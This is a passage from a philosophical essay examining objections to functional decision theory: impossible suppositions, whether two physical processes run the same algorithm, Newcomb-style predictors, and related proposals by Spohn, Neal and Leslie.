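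For such an agent, the possible supposition leads to the impossible one. If she supposes that whatever algorithm she uses recommends both boxes, she is certain that she would still be using δ. Under that supposition, she is therefore certain that δ recommends both boxes, although it is a mathematical fact that it does not. The same reasoning works in reverse, so each supposition makes the other certain. Given some modest assumptions about how suppositions behave, everything else then has the same probability under both.

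Kocurek thinks that people rarely meet this condition, because most cannot observe their own decision-making well enough to know which function describes it. If someone who always orders fish supposes that she had chosen steak, she will more naturally imagine having had different tastes than imagine that the same decision process had led to steak. He allows for exceptions, such as a person who has learned her own algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended.

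Artificial agents are a more serious exception, because MIRI developed FDT for them and some may be able to read their own source code. Kocurek says Counterfactual Robustness may be a more reasonable assumption for these agents. He also notes that FDT's supporters often talk about what FDT recommends rather than what the agent's algorithm recommends, as though the agent knew that her algorithm was FDT. Schwarz noticed the same assumption in 2018 and could not find a reason for it.

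However, knowing one's own code does not by itself make the supposition impossible again. A woman who knows that the winning number was 7 can still suppose that another number had won. In the same way, a program that has read its own code can suppose that its programmers had written something else. Every copy they made of it would then be different too, so the program could still cooperate with its copies. The agent has to hold her algorithm fixed only if she wants her supposition to cover systems that run the same function but have no connection to her. The need for counterpossibles therefore comes mainly from cases like the distant twin, and less from self-knowledge than Kocurek suggests.

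### Can existing theories supply the probabilities?

Kocurek says that philosophers do have something to offer the agents who need counterpossibles, and he lists three families of theories. The first adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and ranks them all by how similar they are to ours. An impossible world need not contain everything that follows from the impossible claims true in it, so supposing a mathematical falsehood no longer implies everything. The second extends causal diagrams to include facts that could not have been otherwise, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. The third explains impossible suppositions as changes in what words mean.

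He then answers Schwarz's worry that the agent's probabilities would stop being probabilities. He thinks Schwarz confuses the logical words the agent uses in her own thinking with the ones a theorist uses to describe her. For example, an intuitionist, a logician who does not accept that every statement is either true or not true, means something different by "not" than most logicians do. Her probability for "A or not A" may be below 1 in her own sense of "not", but it is 1 in the theorist's sense. The laws of probability have to hold only in the theorist's sense.

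The same distinction applies to someone who supposes a contradiction. She can spread her probability over a list of scenarios, some of them impossible, so that the total is 1. In an impossible scenario, both "A" and "not A" may be true as she uses the words. Each can then have a probability of 1 without breaking any rule, because "not A" in her sense no longer means that "A" fails to be true in the scenario. The probability that "A" is true and also fails to be true is still 0, so the charge of incoherence fails. Kocurek does not discuss Joyce's theorem, and his solution does not address Schwarz's other objection to applying the theorem, that the supposed act may never happen.

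An agent also has to find out which counterpossibles are true. Kocurek doubts that one ranking of worlds or one diagram will work for every problem. He suggests that artificial agents might use ordinary machine learning to find which rankings or diagrams earn them the most in typical situations. This might work in practice, but FDT's advice would then depend on how one measures success, which is itself disputed.

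He prefers to think that people who suppose the impossible are changing what their words mean. Someone who says "If Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets" is using "planet" more broadly, not imagining a change in Pluto. To evaluate a counterpossible, an agent looks for combinations of a world and an interpretation of her words that make the "if" part true, and checks whether the rest of the sentence is true in them. This would explain how people can know whether counterpossibles are true, since they are good at imagining that words mean something else.

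In Newcomb's problem, the method needs more than a change of meaning. If the agent only reinterprets the name of her function so that it refers to one that returns "both", the money in box B stays where it is. She also has to consider a world in which the predictor made a different forecast. One natural choice is a world in which everything that actually runs her function, including the distant twin, runs another function instead. That world is possible, and it would give FDT what it needs without any false arithmetic. But choosing it requires a way of telling which physical systems run her function. Kocurek says that only some combinations of meaning and world are reasonable, that context determines which, and that the problem of counterpossibles therefore "lingers".

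### Does causal decision theory imagine the impossible too?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to critics that CDT is no better off. On their account, a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 when it adds 6288 and 1048, while the sum is still 7336. Similarly, a CDT agent who has just two-boxed against a perfect predictor will say that she would have got nothing had she taken one box, so she imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake.

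They use this point against the argument that two-boxing dominates because it always pays $1,000 more. Two-boxing pays more only if one holds the forecast fixed, while one-boxing pays more if one holds fixed the match between forecast and act. They argue that each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between the theories.

Schwarz objected in his report that causal decision theorists imagine the function changing along with the act. He added that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT do not use impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options, and that Pearl's probably does not either.

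Whether Schwarz is right depends on Kocurek's distinction. If "her decision function" names the particular function she uses, and that function returns "both", then supposing that it returns "one box" means supposing something as impossible as anything in FDT. If it means whichever function she uses, the supposition is possible. Schwarz can rely on this second, *de dicto* reading, but so can a defender of FDT. They then disagree about whether the forecast would have changed along with the function. A CDT agent holds the forecast fixed, and so imagines a predictor who modelled her wrongly. That is unlikely but not impossible, unless the story stipulates that the predictor never errs.

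The calculator is a poor example for a similar reason. A broken calculator can show 3159 for 6288 + 1048, so the scene is impossible only if one also insists that the calculator is working properly. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a case in which a cosmic ray makes an agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. A CDT agent who imagines her body departing from her decision function is imagining something odd but not mathematically false, though the oddness may be a reason to distrust her calculation.

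Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger argument, based on determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, a CDT agent can do only one thing, just as her function can have only one output. Anyone who objects that an FDT agent cannot control a mathematical function should therefore also object that a CDT agent cannot control her own act. Causal decision theorists recognise that determinism is a difficulty. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains that if an agent in a deterministic world had chosen differently, it seems that either a law of nature would have failed or the universe would have begun differently. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, a defence of CDT, even offers impossible worlds as one of two ways to resolve the difficulty.

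This is a good answer to the charge that FDT agents are deluded about what they control, but a weaker answer to the complaint that nobody knows what follows from their suppositions. A universe that began differently or had different laws is not a contradiction, and people can often discover what an act causes by experiment. Pearl has explained in detail how to do so, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for the wider kind of dependence that FDT requires. CDT's difficulty would also disappear if the world were not deterministic, but an FDT agent who supposes that her function has another output would still be supposing something impossible, because chance in nature does not make arithmetic less certain.

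## When do two processes run the same algorithm?

To use FDT, an agent has to know what else in the world would change if her function's output did. She also needs to know this to use Kocurek's way of avoiding false arithmetic, in which she imagines that everything now running her function runs another one. Working this out is easy if the processes are all copies of one computer program, but much harder if one of them is a person or a rough model in a predictor's head. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that the task is hopeless because there is no objective fact about which algorithm a physical process is running.

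### Two calculators

MacAskill gives the example of two calculators. One is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign land and is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and no sign wherever the first shows a minus. If someone enters 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, which is a different algorithm from addition. But if people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, both calculators simply add. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and that what they compute depends on how people read the displays, with no deeper fact to discover.

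He concludes that in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor simulates the agent, whether the simulation ran her algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read its inputs and outputs. So FDT recommends taking one box on one reading and both boxes on another.

The calculator example does not quite support this. Suppose the simulation ends by lighting a green or red lamp, and the predictor fills box B if the lamp is green. If green means "one box", the simulation ran the agent's function, and if it means "both boxes", it ran a function that always returns the opposite of hers. On either reading, the lamp would have been the other colour if her function had returned the other act, and the colour determines whether the box is full. She should therefore take one box on either reading, as long as FDT treats a function and its opposite as linked. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive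 dependence only for systems that compute the same function, so they would have to widen the definition slightly.

The decision theorist who compared the bomb case to ransomware in July 2026 proposes a definition of this kind. Two functions f and g count as equivalent if a one-to-one relabelling φ of inputs and outputs turns one into the other, so that g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹. For the calculators, φ leaves the sums unchanged and adds or removes the minus sign on the answers. The relabelling can ignore detail, so every way of typing "2 + 2 =" counts as the same input. It also need not cover every input and output, since one calculator may have a key that the other lacks.

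### A rock that runs every program

Relabelling allows two processes that use different notation to count as running the same algorithm. This looser standard raises the opposite worry, that far too many things will count as running the agent's algorithm.

Philosophers of mind have argued about this since the late 1980s, because many of them think that having a mind consists in running the right sort of program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple type. For example, a rock might pass through four slightly different physical conditions as it warms in the sun. If we label the first and third conditions "A" and the second and fourth "B", then by this argument the rock has run a program that alternates between states A and B. John Searle similarly thought that the wall behind him must contain some pattern of moving molecules that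 matched the structure of the word processor WordStar.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that such matches are too easy to find, because they only have to fit what a system actually did over one period. He argued that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone into the right next state from states it was never in, and responded correctly to inputs it never received. He found that even this was too easy to satisfy, so he added a condition about parts. A complex program's state has many components, like the separate memory cells of a computer, and each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. A brain might meet these conditions for some complicated program, but a rock or a wall almost certainly does not.

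Chalmers's standard suits FDT well because an FDT agent wants to know what would track her function, not what happened to match it once. It also gives a sensible answer about the calculators, which is that they perform the same computation with different labels, as a reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post pointed out.

MacAskill mentions the literature on physical computation and says that Yudkowsky and Soares's best response would be a compelling account of when two processes run the same algorithm. He doubts this would help them, because most accounts rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and since many mappings are possible, many processes will be running many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, then when she supposes that her function returns "both boxes", she would also have to suppose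 a different economy. The economic difference might matter far more than the contents of box B, although it is plainly irrelevant to her choice.

By Chalmers's standard, the economy would have to contain something like a full simulation of a human brain to run the same algorithm as a person. The reader who brought up Chalmers was willing to accept that an agent could then influence the economy without causing anything. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the theory still has to give the right advice when such a match exists.

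That is fair, but two things weaken the example. First, an agent who merely suspects that some such match exists does not know which of her acts goes with a boom and which with a slump, so the possibilities cancel out. Second, if she knows of a particular match, say a trading system that demonstrably computes her function on every input, she is back in the twin dilemma with the distant stranger, with share prices in place of the other prisoner. Someone who would cooperate with the stranger has no obvious reason to ignore the trading system, and if considering the trading system still seems absurd to her, she should probably doubt that she should cooperate with the stranger too.

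### Copies with small differences

Predictors are seldom exact copies of the people they predict. Bentham's Bulldog therefore considers pairs that are similar but not identical, such as himself and his brother, or two successive versions of the AI model Claude, and asks whether one would have answered differently if the other had. The rule in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that all instances of a function change together does not settle this, because each pair involves two different functions. He concludes that FDT has no answer even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

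This goes too far, because two programs can differ at every step and still provably compute the same function. Readers gave the example of bubble sort and quicksort, two different methods of sorting a list. Another reader replied that no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, a classic result in computer science, but programmers can often prove it in particular cases. The same reader made a more serious point, that FDT also has to say how far one output depends on another when the two functions agree only most of the time. That is manageable for a version of quicksort that makes a random error once in every hundred runs. It is harder for a friend's impression of someone, which few people think is that person's own mind plus random errors.

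Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out the structure of these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jessicata (2026) argues that the problem is not well posed. On this view, there are no facts about what one program would output if another gave an output that it does not give, and since FDT needs such facts, nobody can adequately formalise it. MacAskill doubts that there are facts about which program a physical thing is running, whereas jessicata starts from programs that are specified exactly, so answering his calculator example would not answer jessicata's objection. The objection matters least for exact copies, since to suppose that a program returns a certain output is already to suppose that every copy of it does.

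The question also arises for exact copies that receive different inputs. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) describes 1,000 agents who run the same program and cannot communicate. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1 million, and volunteers get nothing. If the agents all see the same things, they must all do the same, so nobody should volunteer. In a second version, each agent has a different serial number. If FDT ranks acts one input at a time, loops tentatively believes that each agent will treat the others as independent because their numbers differ, and that nobody will volunteer. If it ranks whole policies, the agents can settle on "number 1 volunteers and the rest do not", which is worth just under $999,000 to an agent who does not yet know her number. But there are 1,000 equally good policies of this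 kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares's paper includes no rule for choosing among them.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes what he calls a paradox. He imagines someone who is psychologically identical to him up to the moment of a prisoner's dilemma, and who then defects. It seems he should defect too. But if he defects, they run the same algorithm, so he should cooperate, and if he cooperates, they run different algorithms, so he should defect. The paradox depends on this one choice determining whether they share an algorithm. If sharing an algorithm is a matter of how the two people are built, his choice doesn't affect it, and there is a single answer, although he may be unable to find out what it is.

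### Where were you born?

MacAskill thinks that the vast majority of ways to predict someone's choice would not plausibly involve running that person's algorithm or anything like it. The predictor might know only where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English both. She might know how the agent has behaved in the past. Or she might have painted the transparent box green because she knows that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle to leave the box behind. In such cases FDT would treat the link between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for accepting FDT.

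In the nationality case, suppose 1,000 Scots and 1,000 English people take part, and 60% of the Scots take one box while 60% of the English take both. The predictor fills box B for every Scot and leaves it empty for every English person, so she is right 60% of the time.

| | People | Box B | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scots who take one box | 600 | full | $1,000,000 |
| Scots who take both | 400 | full | $1,001,000 |
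| English who take one box | 400 | empty | $0 |
| English who take both | 600 | empty | $1,000 |

One-boxers receive $600,000 on average and two-boxers $401,000, but within each nation two-boxers receive $1,000 more. A CDT agent takes both boxes, and so does an FDT agent who knows how the predictor works, because no one's place of birth depends on what her decision function returns.

An EDT agent who knows how the predictor works also takes both boxes. If she is Scottish, she is already certain that box B is full, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. The theories therefore all agree here, and probably few people would be drawn to taking one box. The nationality predictor is a problem for FDT only if the agent does not know how the predictor made its forecast, or does not know which group she belongs to.

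But if she doesn't know the method, she cannot rule out that the predictor is modelling her. Let m be the probability that the forecast follows her function exactly, and suppose that otherwise it ignores her function. The expected gain from taking one box instead of two is then m × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive when m is above 0.001. So an FDT agent who knows only the usual description of Newcomb's problem will take one box unless she is more than 99.9% sure that nobody has modelled her reasoning.

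MacAskill's example of past behaviour is also weaker than he suggests. For Yudkowsky and Soares, a predictor needs only an accurate representation of the agent's function. If the agent has faced Newcomb's problem fifty times, a list of her choices records what her function returned on almost the same input. If the function had returned something else, the list would have been different. The case is unclear when the record covers other kinds of decision, such as how often she keeps promises, because the answer then depends on which of the function's other outputs would change along with this one.

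Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could simply accept two-boxing in cases like these. MacAskill replied that the theory then loses much of its motivation, because the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor had simulated anyone. A defender can answer that the argument did depend on the predictor being very reliable. In *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, Heighn argues that the predictor is so reliable because she has an accurate model of the agent. Someone who wants to know what a calculator will show for 34 + 42 usually needs to know what function it computes, though she might instead have seen someone else enter the same sum. But it is hard to see how a predictor could be right 99% of the time about people who are free to think the matter over unless she had some grasp of how they think.

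### A Newcomb problem that someone could stage

Neal, the statistician who defends CDT, agrees about very reliable predictors and has worked out in more detail what less reliable ones could do. Many philosophers have regarded Newcomb's problem as a fantasy. Ahmed called it a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. José Luis Bermúdez rejected the real-life examples others had proposed, and challenged anyone who disagreed to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the required beliefs. Neal takes up the challenge with a version that he thinks someone could stage, though for practical, ethical and financial reasons it is unlikely ever to happen.

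In his design, participants enter a facility one at a time and wait in an examination room, where the predictor may examine them. She may also know something of their history. She makes her forecast and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The participant then goes into a deliberation room with paper, pencil and as much time as they like, and is free to change their mind. The predictor is right with probability R, whether participants take one box or both. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one box if R × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which means R must exceed 50.05%. Statistical differences between groups of people are very likely large enough for a predictor to achieve that.

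One of Neal's conditions rules out the Scot who knows the predictor's rule. Nothing a participant knows, including her own background and the progress of her thinking, may affect how likely she thinks it is that the forecast matches her choice. He relaxes this slightly, letting her probability fall within a small margin of R, so that the scenario could happen. She might know, for instance, that the predictor sorts people into categories, but not which way her own category leans. Neal varies how much participants know about the prediction method and argues that taking both boxes is rational in every scenario. To persuade people who feel otherwise, he adds a simpler "impersonal" version of the problem, where he hopes everyday intuitions about cause and effect apply more clearly.

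FDT agents who know that the predictor uses only categories will agree with Neal, which leaves them open to a question one-boxers have long asked two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Yudkowsky and Soares's case against CDT is a refined version of that question. With the figures in the table, the average one-boxer is $199,000 richer than the average two-boxer, so one-boxers could ask FDT agents the same thing. The FDT agent would have to give the kind of answer causal decision theorists have always given, that people with her background do $1,000 better by taking both boxes.

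An FDT agent can defend two-boxing against a predictor who relies purely on statistics. If all FDT agents switched to one-boxing tomorrow, the predictor would go on making the same forecasts, and each of them would lose $1,000. But that depends on how the predictor built her categories. Suppose one category is people who have studied decision theory, and most of them follow FDT. The record of the group's choices is then largely a record of what FDT returns, so an FDT agent in the group should take one box, for much the same reason as she would against a predictor who simulated her. A statistical predictor's forecasts can therefore depend on the agent's function, and the agent may have to know whose choices went into the statistics.

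Neal argues that even a CDT agent should take one box if the predictor works by simulating the agent. His argument relies on functionalism, the view that a mind consists in the right pattern of inner processes, whatever it is made of. He adds that if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, the agent may do best to choose at random.

The argument that leads Neal's CDT agent to one-box also faces MacAskill's problem, because it assumes that there is a fact about whether the predictor's machinery is having the participant's thoughts. Functionalists need an account of when a physical system has the right pattern, and Putnam and Searle used their examples of the rock and the wall to argue that there is no good one. If MacAskill's calculator example refutes FDT, it also threatens Neal's argument.

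Neal and FDT's defenders still disagree about people who merely think alike. Neal compares the prisoner's dilemma and voting in a large election to his impersonal problem. He concludes that, under the usual assumptions, a rational person would defect in the first and stay at home in the second, though he says these assumptions exclude most people's actual motives. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of ten voters, all ten vote.

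### From a lesion to a predictor

If FDT recommends one box against some predictors and two against others, its advice must change at some point, and MacAskill thinks any such point would be arbitrary. Suppose a physical condition S, like the lesion in the smoking problem, makes people inclined to take one box and also, by a separate route, causes money to be put in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that S works through another person, who looks for S and puts in the money if she finds it. MacAskill presumes that a supporter of FDT will now want to recommend one box, because someone is making a prediction. It is hard to see why adding a person should matter so much, when she might hardly understand what she is doing.

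He also imagines changing S itself, making it slightly more complicated and more like an agent at each step until it is a full predictor. At some step, a tiny physical change will switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

An FDT agent can reject the presumption in the first example. Someone who checks for S is in the same position as the predictor who checks only eye colour, so the agent should take both boxes. The choice depends on whether the forecast would have been different had the agent's function returned something else, not on whether there is a person in the middle.

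A sudden change of advice along the sequence is not strange in itself. EDT switches from two boxes to one when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but the two acts have the same expected value at that point, so nothing important changes suddenly. FDT can behave in the same way if dependence comes in degrees. Its advice then changes when an output of "one box" raises the probability that box B is full by 0.1 percentage points. Taking both boxes is better by $1 at 0.0999 points, and taking one box is better by $1 at 0.1001 points. MacAskill's objection therefore succeeds only against a version of FDT on which a process either runs the agent's algorithm or does not. But a version with degrees needs a way to measure them, which was also missing for brothers and rough models.

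The July 2026 post proposes "pragmatic FDT", which is meant to work without a general measure. The agent first calculates what CDT recommends and the value of that recommendation. She then looks for processes that match her own decision process under some relabelling. For each match, she works out the best policy on the assumption that the other process will follow her choice, and weights its value by the probability that the match is real. If the highest weighted value exceeds the value of CDT's recommendation, she adopts the corresponding policy. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

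The post suggests ordinary ways to check whether two processes really match. Exact copies are easy to identify, as is the same code running on two machines. Two chess engines that always choose the same move match for practical purposes, even if they work differently inside. Two negotiators from the same culture may match only in how they respond to a low offer. If the agent cannot look inside a process, she can give it many inputs and look for one where their outputs differ. If a predictor cites a strong record, the agent can ask for randomised trials, which would expose a predictor who relied on a gene.

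With these tools, the agent's choice changes more than once as predictors improve. If the predictor goes by nationality, she takes both boxes. Scots who understand this do best, because the predictor expects them to take one box and they take two. If the predictor is a good judge of character, she usually still takes both. If the predictor actually simulates her, she takes one. If she becomes able to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and two in reality. The post treats each change as a sign that the theory is working, since the agent is always looking for a way to influence the forecast.

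This procedure is sensible, and it answers the worry about the economy, because nobody has found a usable match between a brain and the economy. But the comparison with CDT, as the post states it, has a flaw. Suppose the agent in the twin dilemma begins more than 99.9% sure that her twin will cooperate. CDT then values defecting at more than $1,000,000, since defecting pays $1,001,000 if her twin cooperates. She can get at most $1,000,000 by treating her twin as linked to her, so the match does not beat the CDT figure, and she falls back on CDT and defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. She should not compare a plan that takes account of the link with a figure that assumes there is none, at least when she is sure that the link exists.

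### Two methods, one forecast

In 2026 Bentham's Bulldog turned the worry about arbitrary boundaries into a principle he calls "Equivalent predictions". Under this principle, if two prediction methods always give the same forecasts, a person's choice should not depend on which one the predictor used.

He imagines a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes. In one case, the predictor checks for the gene and puts $3,000 in the first box if the person lacks it and nothing otherwise. The second box holds $1,000. In the other case, the predictor runs a simulation that is 99.9% accurate and errs exactly when a person's gene and choice do not match, so the two methods produce the same forecast for everyone. According to him, FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor used the gene and one box if she used the simulation. To show how odd this is, he supposes that the predictor uses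 both methods at once and that whichever signal arrives first determines the money. Since the signals always agree, he argues, it should not matter which arrives first.

Several readers replied that FDT recommends taking both boxes in each case. If the simulation errs exactly when a person's choice doesn't match her gene, then for someone with the gene who takes one box, the simulation's result will be "both". The forecast depends on the gene, whatever she does, so her function has no influence on it. The section they were answering is in the Effective Altruism Forum copy but not in the one on Bentham's Bulldog's own blog, though the conclusion there still lists the claim among FDT's faults.

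The readers are right if the two methods must agree whatever anyone does. But the example could also mean only that the methods have agreed so far, or that they agree in every case that actually occurs. On this reading, the simulation does respond to the agent's function, and its agreement with the gene is a coincidence that would have ended if she had chosen differently. FDT then does recommend different choices, but the principle is much less obvious. Suppose a thermostat and a timer have happened to switch a boiler on at the same moments all winter. Someone wondering whether opening a window will affect the boiler still needs to know which of them controls it. Likewise, it matters which signal arrives first if the agent might do something that would make the signals disagree.

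A critic can answer that opening a window causes the thermostat to act, whereas nobody causes a past simulation to do anything. This is a good reply for a causal decision theorist, who takes both boxes against any past forecast and so never breaks the principle. But it assumes that only causal influence matters, which FDT's supporters deny, so the principle adds little to the older dispute.

### Does inference bring back evidential decision theory?

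Another of Bentham's Bulldog's readers offered a test that avoids asking what algorithm a thing is "really" running: two computations are linked if knowing the output of one helps to work out the output of the other. By this test the two calculators are linked, whatever the minus sign means. The reader admitted that the test works only for programs whose output is not already obvious. But an agent needs it only to find other instances of herself, and while she is deliberating she does not yet know what she will do. She can assume that her program returns "one box", work out what the predictor must have forecast, then do the same for "both" and compare the results.

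The reader's example is a twin dilemma in which the agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one. Both run the same program, but hers is written in C and his in an imaginary language that differs from C only in that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. She supposes that her program cooperates and considers every step it takes to do so. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, the steps are still a correct run of the program, so the program also cooperates for someone in a blue room whose twin is in a red one. Translating a program from one notation to the other never changes what it does, so her twin cooperates as well. The same reasoning shows that if she defects, so does he, and she therefore cooperates.

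The swap works only if nothing in the program treats the two colours differently. A program that sorted the rooms alphabetically, or one that made agents volunteer if their serial number was 1, would break the symmetry. The agent would then have to examine the program, but she could still do that by ordinary reasoning.

The proposal also avoids most or all of jessicata's objection. An agent who is still deliberating is uncertain what two programs return, so she can ask how a fact about one would bear on the other without knowing what would have been true if a known output had been different. jessicata directs the criticism at Yudkowsky and Soares's formula and explicitly leaves aside related theories, including a "logical" form of EDT.

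Bentham's Bulldog argues, though, that a test that relies on inference leads to EDT. If "helps to work out" means "changes the probability of", then learning that her algorithm chooses both boxes makes the agent more confident that she has the gene. She should then take one box even against a predictor who checks only for the gene. Similarly, learning that her algorithm chooses smoking makes her more confident that she has the lesion, so she should not smoke. FDT then becomes what he calls updateless EDT, which chooses the policy that would be the best news, judged by the probabilities the agent held before she observed anything.

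He considers limiting the test to the outputs of other algorithms, since a lesion is not an algorithm. But someone could add an algorithm that checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. The limited test would again imply that she shouldn't smoke, for no better reason than before.

The reader who proposed the test replied that it does not rely on statistics. In the twin dilemma, the agent deduces her twin's choice from the text of the two programs, without using facts about how often people like her cooperate. If she supposes that her program returns "smoke", she can't deduce anything about a lesion, so the theory does not become EDT as long as she uses only deduction.

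But the agent can rarely rely on deduction alone. A predictor who judges people from long experience has no program that anyone can read, so she has only probabilities to go on. To follow FDT, she must use the correlations that exist because the predictor has understood her and ignore those that come from a gene, but telling the two apart was the original problem.

The problem is less serious for an agent who knows her own program completely. A gene can affect her program's output only by affecting which program she has, and she already knows that. She therefore learns nothing new about her genes or her lungs by working out that the program returns "smoke". Even an updateless EDT agent with this knowledge will smoke, and she will take both boxes against the predictor who checks for the gene.

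She will also refuse the blackmailer who writes to her about termites. Judged before any letter arrives, a policy of paying does nothing to protect the house and costs her $1,000 whenever the house is clean, which is an expected loss of $990 if the chance of termites is 1%. So she gives FDT's answer in both of Yudkowsky and Soares's main cases against EDT.

People do not know their own programs, so a person's choice to smoke can still be evidence about what kind of person she is, and therefore about whether she has the lesion. The tickle defence may help her if her craving already gives her as much evidence as her choice would. If it does not, the inference test leads her not to smoke, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a mistake.

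## Which academic philosophers have come close to the theory, and where do they stop?

Benjamin Levinstein co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the only paper in a leading philosophy journal that argues for FDT, so he seemed to be the one academic who accepted the theory. Bentham's Bulldog took him for an adherent in June 2026 and suggested that only one academic decision theorist accepted FDT, but later revised this, saying he thought the number was "literally zero".

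Levinstein corrected him in a comment, writing, "I never believed in FDT, but I did think it was a fun view." He thought the mistake was reasonable, since he had co-written a paper with Soares arguing for FDT. When they wrote it, he put most of his credence (degree of belief) on CDT. He now puts most of it on EDT because he finds its defender Arif Ahmed very persuasive, although he has recently argued against the theory. *Ben Levinstein*, an undated University of Illinois profile from his time there as an assistant professor, listed him as a proponent of FDT "on some days".

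This doesn't weaken the paper's arguments, since philosophers often defend views they think are probably false. But Levinstein, a decision theorist who worked through FDT in detail, did not end up believing it. He moved to EDT, even though *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the termite blackmail case against EDT. Another reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post suggested that the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga is extremely sympathetic to FDT, but wasn't sure that he accepts it. The claims about Levinstein and Climenhaga are both second-hand.

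Several philosophers have reached some of FDT's verdicts without accepting the theory. Gauthier, Fisher and Greene did so by evaluating dispositions or whole theories, and Neal by pointing out that the agent might be a simulation. Others still ask which act to choose, but revise the usual view of what an agent's choice can bring about.

### Deciding before the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, worked out his own version of causal decision theory in 1976 and was an ardent two-boxer for decades. Like other causal decision theorists, he explained why two-boxers end up poorer by saying that the game rewards irrationality. He later came to find this answer self-pitying, and in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

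He introduces the idea with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers a woman $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and she gets the money if it finds one, whether or not she later drinks. At noon she will have no reason to drink, because the scan will be over. She can foresee this tonight, so it seems she cannot honestly form the intention.

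Spohn thinks the trouble comes from leaving the decision itself out of the causal diagram, which usually contains only acts and events. By the decision he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention, and he adds it as a separate variable. If the woman decides only at noon, it is too late to affect the scan, and she will not drink. But the scientist asked her to be decided by midnight, and a decision made by then causes both the result of the scan and the drinking. If she would pay $1,000 to avoid the sickness, deciding to drink is worth $9,000 to her and deciding not to drink is worth nothing, so she decides to drink. Spohn holds that someone who is still willing to reconsider has not really decided, so at noon she empties the glass without thinking about it again.

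If we remove the decision from the diagram, an arrow seems to run from the drinking back to the scan. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow". It represents the common cause that the simpler diagram leaves out, not backward causation.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Eells, who devised the tickle defence, had already looked for a common cause of the prediction and the choice, and supposed that some unknown factor influences both the predictor and the agent's decision. Because the agent knows her own beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about this factor from her act, so Eells concluded that she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause. If the agent's decision to take one box influences the predictor, then it causes box B to be full, and even a causal decision theorist should decide to take one box.

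This does not commit him to EDT, because he too thinks the agent in the smoking lesion problem should smoke. He then imagines that the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. In that case a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

An FDT agent draws almost the same diagram as Spohn for Newcomb's problem, but puts the output of her function where he puts the decision. Kocurek also describes that output as in effect a common cause of the choice and the prediction. But every arrow in Spohn's full diagram stands for ordinary causation forwards in time, so he doesn't have to suppose false arithmetic or find a test for whether two processes run the same algorithm.

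Spohn has to place the decision before the prediction, although people in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the boxes only when they are standing in front of them. He answers that a rational person may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when she deliberates, just as many people already have a belief about whether there are polar bears in Africa without ever having asked themselves. On this view, the predictor has observed how consistently rational she is. Spohn admits that this may be a weak point in his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists that it is the only one.

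Spohn's argument has a serious weakness, because a two-boxer can agree with him about anyone who really did decide beforehand. But a person who is still undecided in front of the boxes faces the original problem, and her present deliberation has no effect on what the predictor observed. Like Greene's experiments, Spohn's argument also doesn't support FDT's advice about a predictor who died before the agent was born, or about the distant twin.

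### Throwing two stones at once

John Leslie argued that a person could control a duplicate she does not causally affect, 26 years before Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie (1991) imagines a man who crosses a plain and comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He puts out a hand and touches flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure is his exact double with left and right reversed. When he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one at another bird.

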